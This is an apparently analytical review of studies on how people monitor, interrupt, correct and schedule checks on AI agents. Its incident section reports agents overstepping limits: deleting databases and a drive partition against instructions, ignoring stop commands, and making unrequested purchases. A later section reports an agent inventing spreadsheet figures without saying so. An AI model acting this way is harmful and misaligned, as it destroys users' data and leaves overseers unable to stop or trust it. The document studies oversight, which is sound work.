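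PISTA clearly helped people understand and direct the agent, but there is little sign that it helped them get the work right. Participants met only about half of the requirements with either version, though their success varied so much that the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. That conclusion rests largely on what participants said, plus a difference of 0.37 problems per session. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence on steering relies more on self-reports than on performance. They also didn't measure time, so the study can't show whether PISTA lowered f, or whether stepping through the task took more time than it saved on repairs.

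Greater trust has both benefits and risks here. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check its work thoroughly. The success rates don't justify less checking, because they don't show that PISTA's work was better.

Some evidence on time comes from animation, a very different kind of work. *AnimAgents* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which several AI agents help animators take a film from an idea to a storyboard. The user can select one element, such as a character, and have an agent revise it without regenerating everything else. A stop button interrupts the agents and restores their earlier state. Sixteen professional creators developed one short-film concept with this system and another with a single agent that used the same language and image models.

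Tasks took an average of 34.4 units of time with AnimAgents and 39.6 with the single agent, a reduction of 13%. The paper doesn't define the units, but they are presumably minutes, since each task had a 40-minute slot. Creators rated AnimAgents significantly higher for revising outputs. The difference in ratings for full creative control just missed significance (p = 0.06). When creators felt they lacked full control, it was often because the coordinating agent had misunderstood a request. For example, one creator asked for a key image of the film and got a character design.

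Local edits may explain only part of the time saved. AnimAgents also sorted the material onto separate boards and kept the visual style more consistent, and participants mostly attributed the improvement to being able to find earlier work and having less inconsistency to fix. Sessions ended once the required images were complete and the creator was satisfied, so shorter sessions could partly mean that creators were satisfied sooner. The number of revision requests hardly changed, from 8.9 to 8.2 per session. Their share of messages fell from 40% to 30%, mainly because creators sent more messages directing the overall work.

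In *SHRIMP* (2026), people planned household tasks for a robot, and some found it easier to edit the robot's plan directly than to explain in words what they wanted. Sabouri and colleagues similarly concluded that once PISTA users had found the faulty step, their remaining difficulty was phrasing the correction. A spreadsheet agent can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving ordinary cells that the analyst already knows how to overwrite.

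### Measuring how well an agent takes direction

A numerical measure of controllability would be useful. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, propose one for steerability, which is how well an agent exposes and responds to human control while it works. Steerability is only part of controllability, because it excludes repairs that a person makes by hand.

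Their definition starts with a run of the agent, τ, which is a sequence of actions. The agent groups these actions into segments, each with a control point at which a person can step in. At control point m, the user makes an intervention, uₘ, and the agent carries on, producing a changed run, τ′. Let τ* be the run that the user's intervention ought to have produced. Response steerability is then

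S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

where sim measures how similar the two runs are, and E is the average over control points and interventions.

Suppose the analyst steps in after the data cleaning and tells the agent to drop the duplicates. It does so, but it also replaces her bar chart with a pie chart. If similarity is the share of the report's four steps that turn out as intended, the agent scores 0.75 for this intervention. If it follows a second intervention exactly, it scores 1 for that one, and S, the average of the two, is 0.875.

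An agent could get a perfect S and still be hard to steer because it never stops at a useful moment. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore add structural steerability:

S_struct = sim(G, G*)

G is the agent's division of the task into segments and control points, and G* is the division derived from an expert's demonstration. An agent that asked the analyst about fonts but not about overlapping regions would do badly on this measure.

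They distinguish steerability from two properties that people easily confuse with it. Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of a request matches what the user meant. Verifiability is how often a person judges the output correctly. The sales agent might be steerable in that it follows every correction perfectly, but if the analyst can't see the duplicates, she won't ask it to remove them.

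These definitions would be laborious to apply because somebody has to specify the correct run for every intervention, even though several runs might be equally good. The score also depends on the choice of similarity measure. A bigger drawback here is that S ignores the user's effort, which is the "how easily" in Roy, Zhang and Vogel's definition. Two agents could both score 1 even if one needs a click and the other a long prompt that restates the whole task. Sabouri and colleagues say there is no established measure of steerability from the human side, which is partly why they relied on ratings. For the analyst's decision, timing a few repairs would be more useful than computing S.

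### When users can't stop an agent or undo its work

Repair cost was 1.5 in the worst case so far, but some failures can't be repaired at all. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used two public databases to study 695 incidents in which AI systems harmed or failed people who used or encountered them. They identified 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern a user's ability to limit, stop or reverse what the system does. An incident can count as more than one kind.

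| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| The user tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and this fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo the action, correct the outcome or properly make up for it | 42 | 20 |

These are counts of publicly reported incidents, so they don't measure how common each failure is in everyday use. The collection covers a decade and includes smart speakers and companion chatbots, which are not agents of the kind in the sales example. It is more useful for understanding how control breaks down.

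Instructions constrain an agent only weakly. A Replit coding agent deleted a company's production database even though its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain that the agent treats a prohibition in a prompt as just one more request to weigh. Unlike read-only access, a prohibition doesn't make changes impossible.

Stop commands can fail too. An agent called OpenClaw kept deleting emails from the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta while she repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she got to her computer and ended the process. In another case, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to have helped much.

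An action can be undone only if it leaves intact what is needed to reverse it. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, and the agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, took a member off a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. The member had no connection to the agent or its user. The expected-time formula doesn't cover such cases, because it counts only the user's own time and assumes that a finite amount of it will fix any failure.

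To make an agent's work reversible, designers have to limit it to actions that preserve what a reversal needs, for instance by having it work on copies or save a version before each change. Adding an undo button afterwards isn't enough. Many of these limits are up to whoever deploys the agent. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that a version that could only report back would have returned a list.

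### Can automation and control both be high?

Ben Shneiderman, who defended direct manipulation in the 1997 debate, later argued that automation and human control are two separate dimensions and that designers should aim for high values of both. The ten-level scale of automation and the levels commonly used for self-driving cars combine them into one dimension, so that more automation always means less control. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) gives two counterexamples. A programmable thermostat gives people better control of the temperature at home, and cruise control helps drivers manage their speed.

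The sales report can combine high or low automation with high or low control. Building it by hand involves little automation and a lot of control. A script that emails clients a locked file every month involves a lot of automation and little control. A fixed form that accepts three totals and allows no changes is low on both. An agent that builds a workbook with live formulas, works on copies and keeps earlier versions is high on both.

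The thermostat and cruise control are easy cases, however, because each has one main setting with a visible effect and the user has time to react. A workbook has hundreds of cells, and an agent can do irreversible damage in seconds. Of the 60 incidents in which people had no time to stop a visible failure, 54 involved high autonomy. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, so reducing autonomy doesn't guarantee control. But more autonomy seems to make some controls harder to provide.

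PISTA is a fairer test of Shneiderman's claim, because the same agent did the work in both versions. Participants felt more in control, and success was about the same. So at least the feeling of control can increase without taking work away from the agent. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), people gained control by giving up some automation. In a spreadsheet program, 18 of 20 participants felt more in control with an assistant that guided them and let them automate selected steps than with a fully automatic one, as did 16 of 20 in the design program Figma. Eleven of the 20 found full automation a gamble. Designers can sometimes avoid the trade-off between control and automation, but many products still impose it.

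*You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) raises the more fundamental objection that giving users control over an AI model can do harm if they don't properly understand how it works. An experiment by Kandul et al. (2023) gives this worry some support. Participants predicted whether a simulated spaceship would land successfully. They predicted an AI pilot's success less well than a human pilot's, and they underestimated how much harder the AI was to predict. The researchers doubt that people can control AI effectively, at least in some contexts.

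Cimolino et al. (2023) observed people who don't usually play video games trying two partly automated action games. Some believed that they controlled actions that were automated, while others stopped believing that they could control the games at all. With an agent, the first mistake might lead a user to assume that her correction had taken effect when it hadn't, and the second might lead her not to make one.

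But fixing an agent's work usually requires more knowledge of the work than of the model. The analyst may not know how a language model works, but she knows that two of her regions share customers, so she can judge better than the agent whether to delete a row. The objection is stronger when a user adjusts the agent itself, or when someone without her experience edits the workbook. A new manager might see two identical orders, assume that one is a duplicate and delete a real sale. Live formulas would then carry that error into the totals as quickly as they would a correction. Saved versions limit the damage only if someone notices the error.

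Good controls can also help users understand the agent's work. PISTA's users explained more fully what the agent had done, so showing the steps seems to answer part of the objection that users lack this understanding. But extra control increased mental effort in several studies cited by *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, and this can lead people to use the controls less even when they work. In *SHRIMP*, editing the plan increased workload significantly only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks. The robot needs the least correction on tasks like that, so users would lose very little if they could skip the editing there.

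## Taking over single steps of a task

The analyst can correct the workbook before the agent finishes it. If she is watching when the agent starts to total the regional files with the duplicate orders still in them, she can pause it, delete the duplicates herself and let it carry on with the totals and the chart. Whether this takes less time than repairing the finished workbook depends on how long she has to watch and whether the agent continues correctly from her changes.

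### Pause, act, resume

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, describe a browser extension for handovers of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next action, highlights the button or field it means to use, and explains why.
2. The person has up to five seconds to object. If she does nothing, the agent goes ahead.
3. If she pauses the agent or rejects the action, she works on the page herself while the extension records her clicks and typing.
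4. A language model cleans up this record, dropping stray scrolls and mouse movements, and rewrites it as a list of actions in the same form as the agent's own.
5. When she presses "resume", the agent chooses its next action from the current page and the full history, hers included.

She can do this as often as she likes. On the ten-level scale of automation this is level 6, because silence counts as consent.

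In one example, the agent had to find a post in a forum about space. It opened the list of forums and got stuck there. A person clicked through to the right forum and pressed "resume", and the agent found the post and opened its comments.

The agent needs a record of the analyst's actions because it can't always tell from a changed page why the page changed. If she deletes 40 duplicate rows, an agent that sees only the new sheet might mistake the missing rows for lost data and copy them back in. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that relies partly on the user for this information. When the user takes control of the agent's browser, the interface prompts her to tell the agent about any changes.

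### Where handovers go wrong

An agent usually acts on a screenshot, which can be out of date by the time it acts. In a colour-matching game described in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), the agent chose a cyan swatch, but the swatches moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, which would have landed on orange. A separate monitoring program discarded the click, and the agent chose again and solved the task. The analyst could cause the same problem by sorting a sheet while the agent is about to write to row 40. A pause button prevents this only if it also cancels the action already under way.

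The agent can also see a user's change and misread it. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers worked alongside an agent in the design program Figma. The designers could see each step on the canvas and wanted to jump in, but they held back because the agent sometimes misinterpreted or reversed their edits. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than CowPilot's GPT-4o, but conflicts still occurred because the software around the model couldn't distinguish the designer's changes from the agent's own.

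Son and colleagues then built a second version, CLEO, which tracks the user's edits and determines whether each one should change the agent's plan or is separate work. Twelve designers used it over two days, and in about a third of 255 turns they worked at the same time as the agent. That suggests people will step in if the agent takes their edits into account, though these were different designers in longer sessions. The study aimed to describe how designers share the work, not to measure whether they finished sooner.

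Sometimes the agent carries on with its old plan after receiving a correction. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour, running three web tasks at once, and several found that it ignored changes they had made to the plan. Four participants wanted to correct a step that the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there, which PISTA allows through its branches.

The person also has to catch up on what the agent has done, and some of the twelve found this hard after being busy with another task. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives returning users a summary and a replay of the agent's actions.

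### CowPilot's results and the cost of watching

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of common kinds of website, with three of the authors acting as users. They counted the agent's steps, the person's steps and the number of interventions. They also compared two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who did the task | Success | Agent steps | Human steps | Interventions per task |
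|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama with a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | – |

With GPT-4o, people took only 15% of the steps, and success roughly doubled compared with the agent alone. The improvement of six percentage points over a person alone is much less certain, because it amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The users also knew the tool unusually well, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which they tested the agent alone and with help may have affected the comparison. With Llama, people did fewer than half the steps they would have done alone, but they succeeded less often.

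The paper also reports "agent-driven completion" of 52% for GPT-4o and treats it as a sign of how well the agent recovers after help. The measure counts tasks in which the agent took the last step, including those in which nobody intervened. GPT-4o finished 48% of tasks with no help, so the 52% figure is weak evidence of how well it does after resuming. A better measure would be the share of interventions after which the agent finished correctly without further help.

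Step counts also don't show how much of a person's time a task takes, because CowPilot requires someone to watch even while the agent is acting. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use it for 20 tasks each, half of them standard tasks and half of their own choosing. The standard tasks took 117 seconds on average, with the person acting for 24 seconds and the agent for the rest. The tasks people chose themselves took 86 seconds, with the person acting for 14.

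The expected-time formula left out the agent's running time because the analyst was doing something else. If she watches, it counts. Suppose she watches for w minutes. If the agent goes wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, she spends t minutes correcting the step and h minutes handing the work back. If she doesn't watch, each failure costs her a repair of f H afterwards. Watching saves time when

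w < (1 − p) × (f H − t − h)

This assumes that she notices the error, that the agent finishes correctly from there, and that she reviews the finished report either way. The results below use H = 60, six minutes of watching, and five minutes to correct a step and hand back the work.

| Chance of acceptance (p) | Repair cost (f) | Repairing afterwards | Watching and stepping in | Effect of watching |
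|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 minutes | 8.5 minutes | saves 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 9 minutes | 8.5 minutes | saves 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 minutes | 7 minutes | loses 1 |

So watching makes most sense when an agent fails often and leaves a mess. If its workbook has live formulas, she may as well let it finish. The savings also depend on clean handovers. If half of them failed in the first row, and she then had to do the full 30-minute repair anyway, watching would cost her a minute more than it saved. (How often she should look, if she doesn't watch continuously, is a question for the next section.)

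Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* intervened for different reasons. They corrected wrong clicks and got the agent out of loops, but they also stepped in when they realised they had left something out of their request, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. A more accurate agent wouldn't have prevented these interventions, because the user hadn't stated the preference. Others took over to handle dropdown menus and captchas, or stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo.

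The 20 participants also differed in whether they gave control back, and the researchers sorted them into four styles. Some rarely intervened. Others stepped in briefly and early, then let the agent continue. A third group alternated with the agent often, and a fourth came in late and finished the task themselves. The grouping method returns as many groups as the researchers request, so the number four has no special significance. But the late finishers matter for design, because an agent's ability to resume well doesn't help users who never hand control back.

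### What simulated users can and can't show

Testing handovers with people is slow, so researchers often have a language model play the user. Mozannar and colleagues did this with 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions have short, checkable answers. Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly by itself. It answered 42.6% correctly with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, and 51.9% when the simulated user ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each question.

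The agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the stronger model and 10% with the better-informed one. The researchers take this as evidence that even light human feedback can help a lot. However, the simulated user also commented on the agent's plan before the agent started, and answered the question itself whenever the agent gave no answer. In the 51.9% run, the simulated user answered 18% of the tasks itself, or about 29 of the 162. The improvement over the agent alone was about 35 tasks. Since the paper doesn't report how many of those 29 answers were right, they could account for most of the improvement or none of it.

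More importantly here, the simulated user had no tools, so it could advise the agent or answer for it but couldn't take over the browser and do a step. The experiment is therefore closer to asking a colleague than to the handover in CowPilot.

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) tested the same agent with simulated and real users. Their system lets the user and the agent act on a shared workspace without taking turns, and notifies each when something changes. The tasks were planning trips, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. In the simulated tests, GPT-4o played the user and had information about each task that the agent lacked.

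Working with a simulated user improved the results the team delivered, but the team often ran out of steps before delivering anything. The table shows results for GPT-4o alone and for the version of the collaborative agent that first decides whether to act, send a message or wait.

| Task | Delivered, agent alone | Delivered, with simulated user | Quality if delivered, alone | Quality if delivered, with simulated user |
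|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 87% | 74% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Related work | 96% | 97% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Data analysis | 99% | 89% | 0.41 | 0.43 |

If missing results count as zero, average quality with the simulated user rises from 0.56 to 0.64 for related work but falls slightly for the other two tasks.

With real users, the same collaborative agent delivered a result in all 150 sessions, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the 99 participants' persistence in finishing the task. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of trip-planning sessions, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. However, the autonomous agent had only the original request, so it couldn't learn preferences that users mentioned later. The study also didn't include a comparison with people working alone, so these figures don't show that the agent saved anyone time.

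Real users took some steps themselves. Between 21% and 32% of their actions changed the shared workspace directly, and the rest were for coordinating with the agent. The agent did worst at coordination. The researchers found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions, and in 40% the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by ignoring earlier feedback. In a smaller test with professional travel planners and data analysts, 70% preferred this free-form arrangement to strict turns, so a formal pause may not be the best way to let people intervene.

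Simulated users are useful for finding faults in an agent. In *Collaborative Gym*, the errors that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real users too (a rank correlation of 0.80). But the simulations badly underestimated how often people would finish the task, and they can't measure how long a person takes to notice and fix a problem. A real person may also notice an error and leave it. One of Magentic-UI's twelve testers saw that the system had found five of six recipes and decided that was probably good enough. Another realised that the system was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site and trusted it anyway.

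### People and agents on the same 16 tasks

Knowing how people and agents do the same job helps in deciding which steps to take over. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks. The researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task and recorded their screens, clicks and typing. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

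Programs checked the work at several points in each task, so the scores give credit for partial success. They aren't the share of tasks whose output someone could have used without changes.

| Skill | People | Agents, average |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation and administration | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% |
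| All tasks | 84.6% | 47.3% |

On tasks that both humans and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The paper's introduction gives a range of "88.3–96.6% faster", but the higher figure compares the number of actions, which doesn't measure speed, especially since the recordings broke human work into smaller actions than the agents' work.

The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. The researchers estimated costs only for OpenHands, and their estimates leave out the time people spend checking or correcting its work. That time would easily cost more than the agent. If a repair takes half as long as doing the task by hand, and costs half as much, each failure adds about $12.

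Some of the failures were also hard to see. In one task, an agent had to extract figures from images of bills. It couldn't read them, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. In another, an agent struggled to read the company reports a user had supplied and looked for reports online instead. The paper gives examples of fabrication but no rate. Such failures limit how much stepping in can help, because CowPilot's users usually intervened when the agent was visibly stuck or clicked something obviously wrong, and an agent that invents its data appears to be making good progress. Wang, Shao and colleagues had hoped that a running summary of the agent's steps would let people catch such errors, but the summaries tended to repeat the instruction, such as extracting data from the receipts, even when the agent had done something else.

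The form of an agent's work can also make it awkward to take over. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design, whereas people mostly used ordinary applications. An agent might write a report in a text format that programs can easily handle and convert it to a Word document only at the end. If the analyst takes over halfway through, she may find a script instead of the spreadsheet she expected.

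### What the speed figures mean

The freelancers who used AI for parts of their work, such as getting ideas for a design, were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it. Those who gave it whole tasks were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug what it produced.

These figures seem to support handing over steps instead of whole tasks, but they come from very few people. About a quarter of the 48 workflows involved AI, which is roughly 12, and three quarters of those used it for parts of the task. That leaves about three people who handed over everything, so one slow worker could account for much of the difference. The workers also chose how to use AI. Wang, Shao and colleagues note that those with less expertise were more likely to hand over whole tasks, and such people might have been slower anyway. Unlike a randomised trial, this study can't separate the effect of AI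 from the effect of who chooses to use it.

The study's claim that teaming people with agents "improves efficiency by 68.7%" comes from one demonstration and is not an average across the study. Manus had failed some data-analysis work because it couldn't navigate the folders. After a person gathered the files, Manus did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. If "faster" means less time, as it does elsewhere in the paper, an analysis that takes a person an hour would take about 19 minutes. The paper doesn't make clear whether the measured time includes what the person spent finding the files.

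The demonstration shows that a person can save a task by doing one small step, much as in CowPilot's forum example. But the case was nearly ideal, because the obstacle was obvious, it came at the start, and the agent could do everything after it. Agents got stuck on finding files in only 12.5% of the data-analysis cases. They made calculation errors in 37.5%, often because they had misunderstood the instructions, and fetching the files wouldn't have fixed those errors.

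Taking over wasn't always necessary. When the researchers gave an agent a record of how a person had handled the bills, it looked at them one at a time, as the person had, and extracted the data correctly. A similar record didn't help Manus find its files, probably because it already had the right method but couldn't carry it out. An agent that lacks a method may need only an explanation, which the analyst can reuse next month, but if it can't open the right folder, she has to fetch the files every time.

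## How often to stop a long task and check

If the analyst doesn't want to watch the agent the whole time, she can have it stop at checkpoints. The longer the agent runs between checkpoints, the more likely it is to have made an error by the time she checks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes four steps without an error 81% of the time, ten steps about 60% of the time, and twenty steps 36% of the time. To complete ten steps without an error 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99% of the time.

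These figures come from multiplying the chances of success for each step, which is correct only if errors are independent, and often they aren't. An agent that misreads a request may get several steps wrong for the same reason and then get every step of the next request right, so error-free runs are more common than the multiplication suggests. Agents also sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. Still, the calculation explains why an agent that looks reliable step by step can often fail on a long task.

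### A worked example

Suppose a job has ten steps. Each takes the agent 2 minutes, and each check takes the analyst 3. When she finds an error, the agent goes back to the previous checkpoint and redoes everything since. With k steps between checks, one attempt at a stretch of work takes 2k + 3 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.95^k, so the agent needs 1 / 0.95^k attempts on average. There are 10 / k stretches, which makes the expected time for the whole job

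(10 / k) × (2k + 3) / 0.95^k

The table also gives the results for a less accurate and a more accurate agent.

| Checks | 90% per step | 95% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 66 minutes | 38 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Every five steps | 44 minutes | 34 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Every two steps | 43 minutes | 39 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Every step | 56 minutes | 53 minutes | 51 minutes |

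When the agent gets 95% of steps right, a check halfway saves almost five minutes, but checking every step takes 14 minutes longer than checking once at the end. Above about 97.6%, the single check at the end is fastest.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that she finds every error at the next check, and that the agent redoes the whole stretch with the same chance of success as before. The assumption that it redoes the whole stretch matters a lot. Suppose instead that she looks through the steps, at half a minute each, until she finds the first wrong one, and the agent redoes the work only from there. At 95%, the job then takes about 31.5 minutes whether or not she checks halfway, plus the time to explain each correction, which is the same in both cases. If an agent lets her correct a single step and continue from it, as PISTA does, the extra checkpoint saves her almost no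 time.

If she does other work while the agent runs, only the checks take up her time. They take 5 minutes on average with one check at the end, and almost 8 with a check every five steps. The single check therefore looks better for saving her time, provided that checking ten steps takes no longer than checking five.

She may also be away when the agent stops. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, in which interactive sessions with its Claude models spent about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to answer. Not all of that waiting was for approvals, but the figure suggests a stop can last much longer than the check itself. In the 95% example, if she comes to each check more than about five minutes late, checking halfway no longer finishes the job sooner.

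### A model for placing the checks

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) develops a more detailed version of this calculation. The researchers first observed eight people supervising existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take over at any time, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look.

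Most participants handled errors in the same four stages. They checked the result on the final screen. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's history from the beginning. Then they told the agent how to correct the faulty step and waited while it redid the rest. Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of 40 trials and correction in 33.

The exceptions matter just as much to the analyst. In three runs of a cooking game, participants could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later. In two trials with invoices, participants downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed the minor errors by hand. The model leaves out fixing errors by hand, although this may well be the quickest option for a small error in a workbook.

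For each step, the model needs the agent's chance of getting it right, the time a person takes to check the work at that point, the time to inspect the step when looking for an error, and the time the agent takes to redo it. Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish is then

T(i, j) = C + P × B(j) + Σ Fₘ × (Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + B(m − 1))

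C is the time to check the work at step j, and P is the chance that the work is right. B(j) is the expected time still needed after step j with the best possible choice of later checks. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could have occurred, and Fₘ is the chance that it occurred at step m. If it did, the person spends time Dₘ finding the error and Kₘ explaining the correction, the agent spends time Rₘ redoing steps m to j, and the calculation continues from step m − 1, the last correct step.

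A program solves this by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. It finds the best next checkpoint from each earlier step until it reaches the beginning. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the program recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps. Kₘ doesn't affect where the checks go, because every error has to be corrected no matter when the person finds it.

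In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check at nearly every step when the agent was right at most 70% of the time, and only one check, at the end, when it was right 99% of the time. When four steps in the middle were much less reliable than the others, the checks clustered there. The checks were further apart when each one took longer. They were also further apart when diagnosing errors or redoing work was faster, for the same reason that single-step corrections made the halfway check nearly worthless in the analyst's example.

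Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedules with randomly placed checks. Each of their three tasks took only slightly longer on average with random checks at the best frequency than with the model's schedule. The steps within each task were equally reliable in these simulations, so the results show only that for such tasks, getting the number of checks about right matters more than placing them perfectly. The analyst knows that cleaning the data is the risky step in her job, so a check straight after it might be worth more than several evenly spaced ones.

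She also breaks the model's assumption that the user doesn't know the task well and so has to search for errors from the beginning. Two participants who were experienced at the cooking game went straight to the places where errors were likely. The model also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that errors carry forward, and that if the work is right at a checkpoint, all earlier steps were right too. But the analyst could easily approve a sensible-looking chart built on duplicate orders.

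### How much time the model's checks saved

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and errors in advance and varied the order of the tasks and the position of the error.

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by checkpoints |
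|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Playing the cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, or by 13.5%. They cut it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred to check at the end.

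The 13.5% figure is probably too high for everyday use, because the main comparison seems to leave out the trials without errors. Each participant did six trials with an error and one without, and the comparison covers 144 pairs of trials, which is exactly three pairs, or six trials, per participant. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of runs would contain no error, and a checkpoint only adds time to those runs.

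Most of the time saved was also time spent waiting for the agent. The agent's work took up 78% of the total time, while participants spent 13% on confirming and 9% on diagnosing. Checkpoints reduced the time spent on redoing by 22% and on diagnosing by 17%, or about four seconds of diagnosis per task. They also increased the time spent on confirming, by an amount the paper doesn't report, so participants may have worked as long as before or longer. This would matter to the analyst if she has other work to do, but not to someone who just waits for the agent.

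But each confirmation took 38% less time on average, because participants had to consider only the latest steps. If the analyst's checks got shorter by the same proportion, the time she spends when checking every five steps would fall from almost 8 minutes to 4.8, about the same as with a single check at the end.

Participants were unreliable judges of when to check. They wanted frequent checks on important tasks such as planning a trip and few on trivial ones such as adding groceries to a cart, but the agent often failed at filling carts. A schedule based on actual error rates would stop more often on that task than users expect, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could annoy users. Their model minimises only time, so it treats deleting a file like any other step that takes as long to redo. They suggest adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent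 is.

### Predicting when a person will want to step in

Error rates don't capture a user's preferences, such as a favourite brand of toothpaste. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, the study that recorded 20 people using CowPilot, Guo and colleagues therefore trained models to predict interventions directly. The models use the history of the task, the current page and the agent's proposed next action to predict the three main kinds of intervention (correcting errors, enforcing preferences and helping with awkward websites). At each step, the model determines whether the agent should ask the user or continue.

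They trained the models on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251, leaving out the users who never intervened. Users intervened at 37 of the test steps. The counts in this table follow from the rates that Guo and colleagues report.

| Model | Steps predicted correctly | Times it would ask | Interventions anticipated, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 251 | 37 |
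| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 44 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 67 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 75 | 16 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | about 220 | 34 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85.3% | 16 | 8 |

Guo and colleagues describe their result as a 61.4–63.4% improvement in accuracy over the untrained models. These figures are percentage points, and the starting point was very low because untrained Gemma asked at almost every step. Never asking would have gained the same 61.4 points over untrained Gemma. Training did improve the timing of the questions. Half of the trained model's questions came at steps where the user had intervened, compared with about one in five for the commercial models. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, so a user who checked only when it asked would miss most of the moments when people had stepped in.

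Training a separate model for each style of user generally helped, except for people who tend to take over late and finish the task themselves. The researchers had only 11 interventions from that group.

A deeper problem with learning from past interventions is that the data leave out errors everybody overlooks, because people step in only when they notice something. If users never notice invented figures in a spreadsheet, a model trained on their behaviour learns to continue past them. Zhou and colleagues' model can still schedule a check for invented figures if someone has measured how often the agent produces them.

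Guo and colleagues then built the predictions into a new version of the browser extension, PlowPilot, which prompts the user for help only when it predicts they will want to intervene. Sixteen people, four of them from the original group, tried it and answered six questions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those the original 20 had given CowPilot. For instance, agreement that the agent made the work faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

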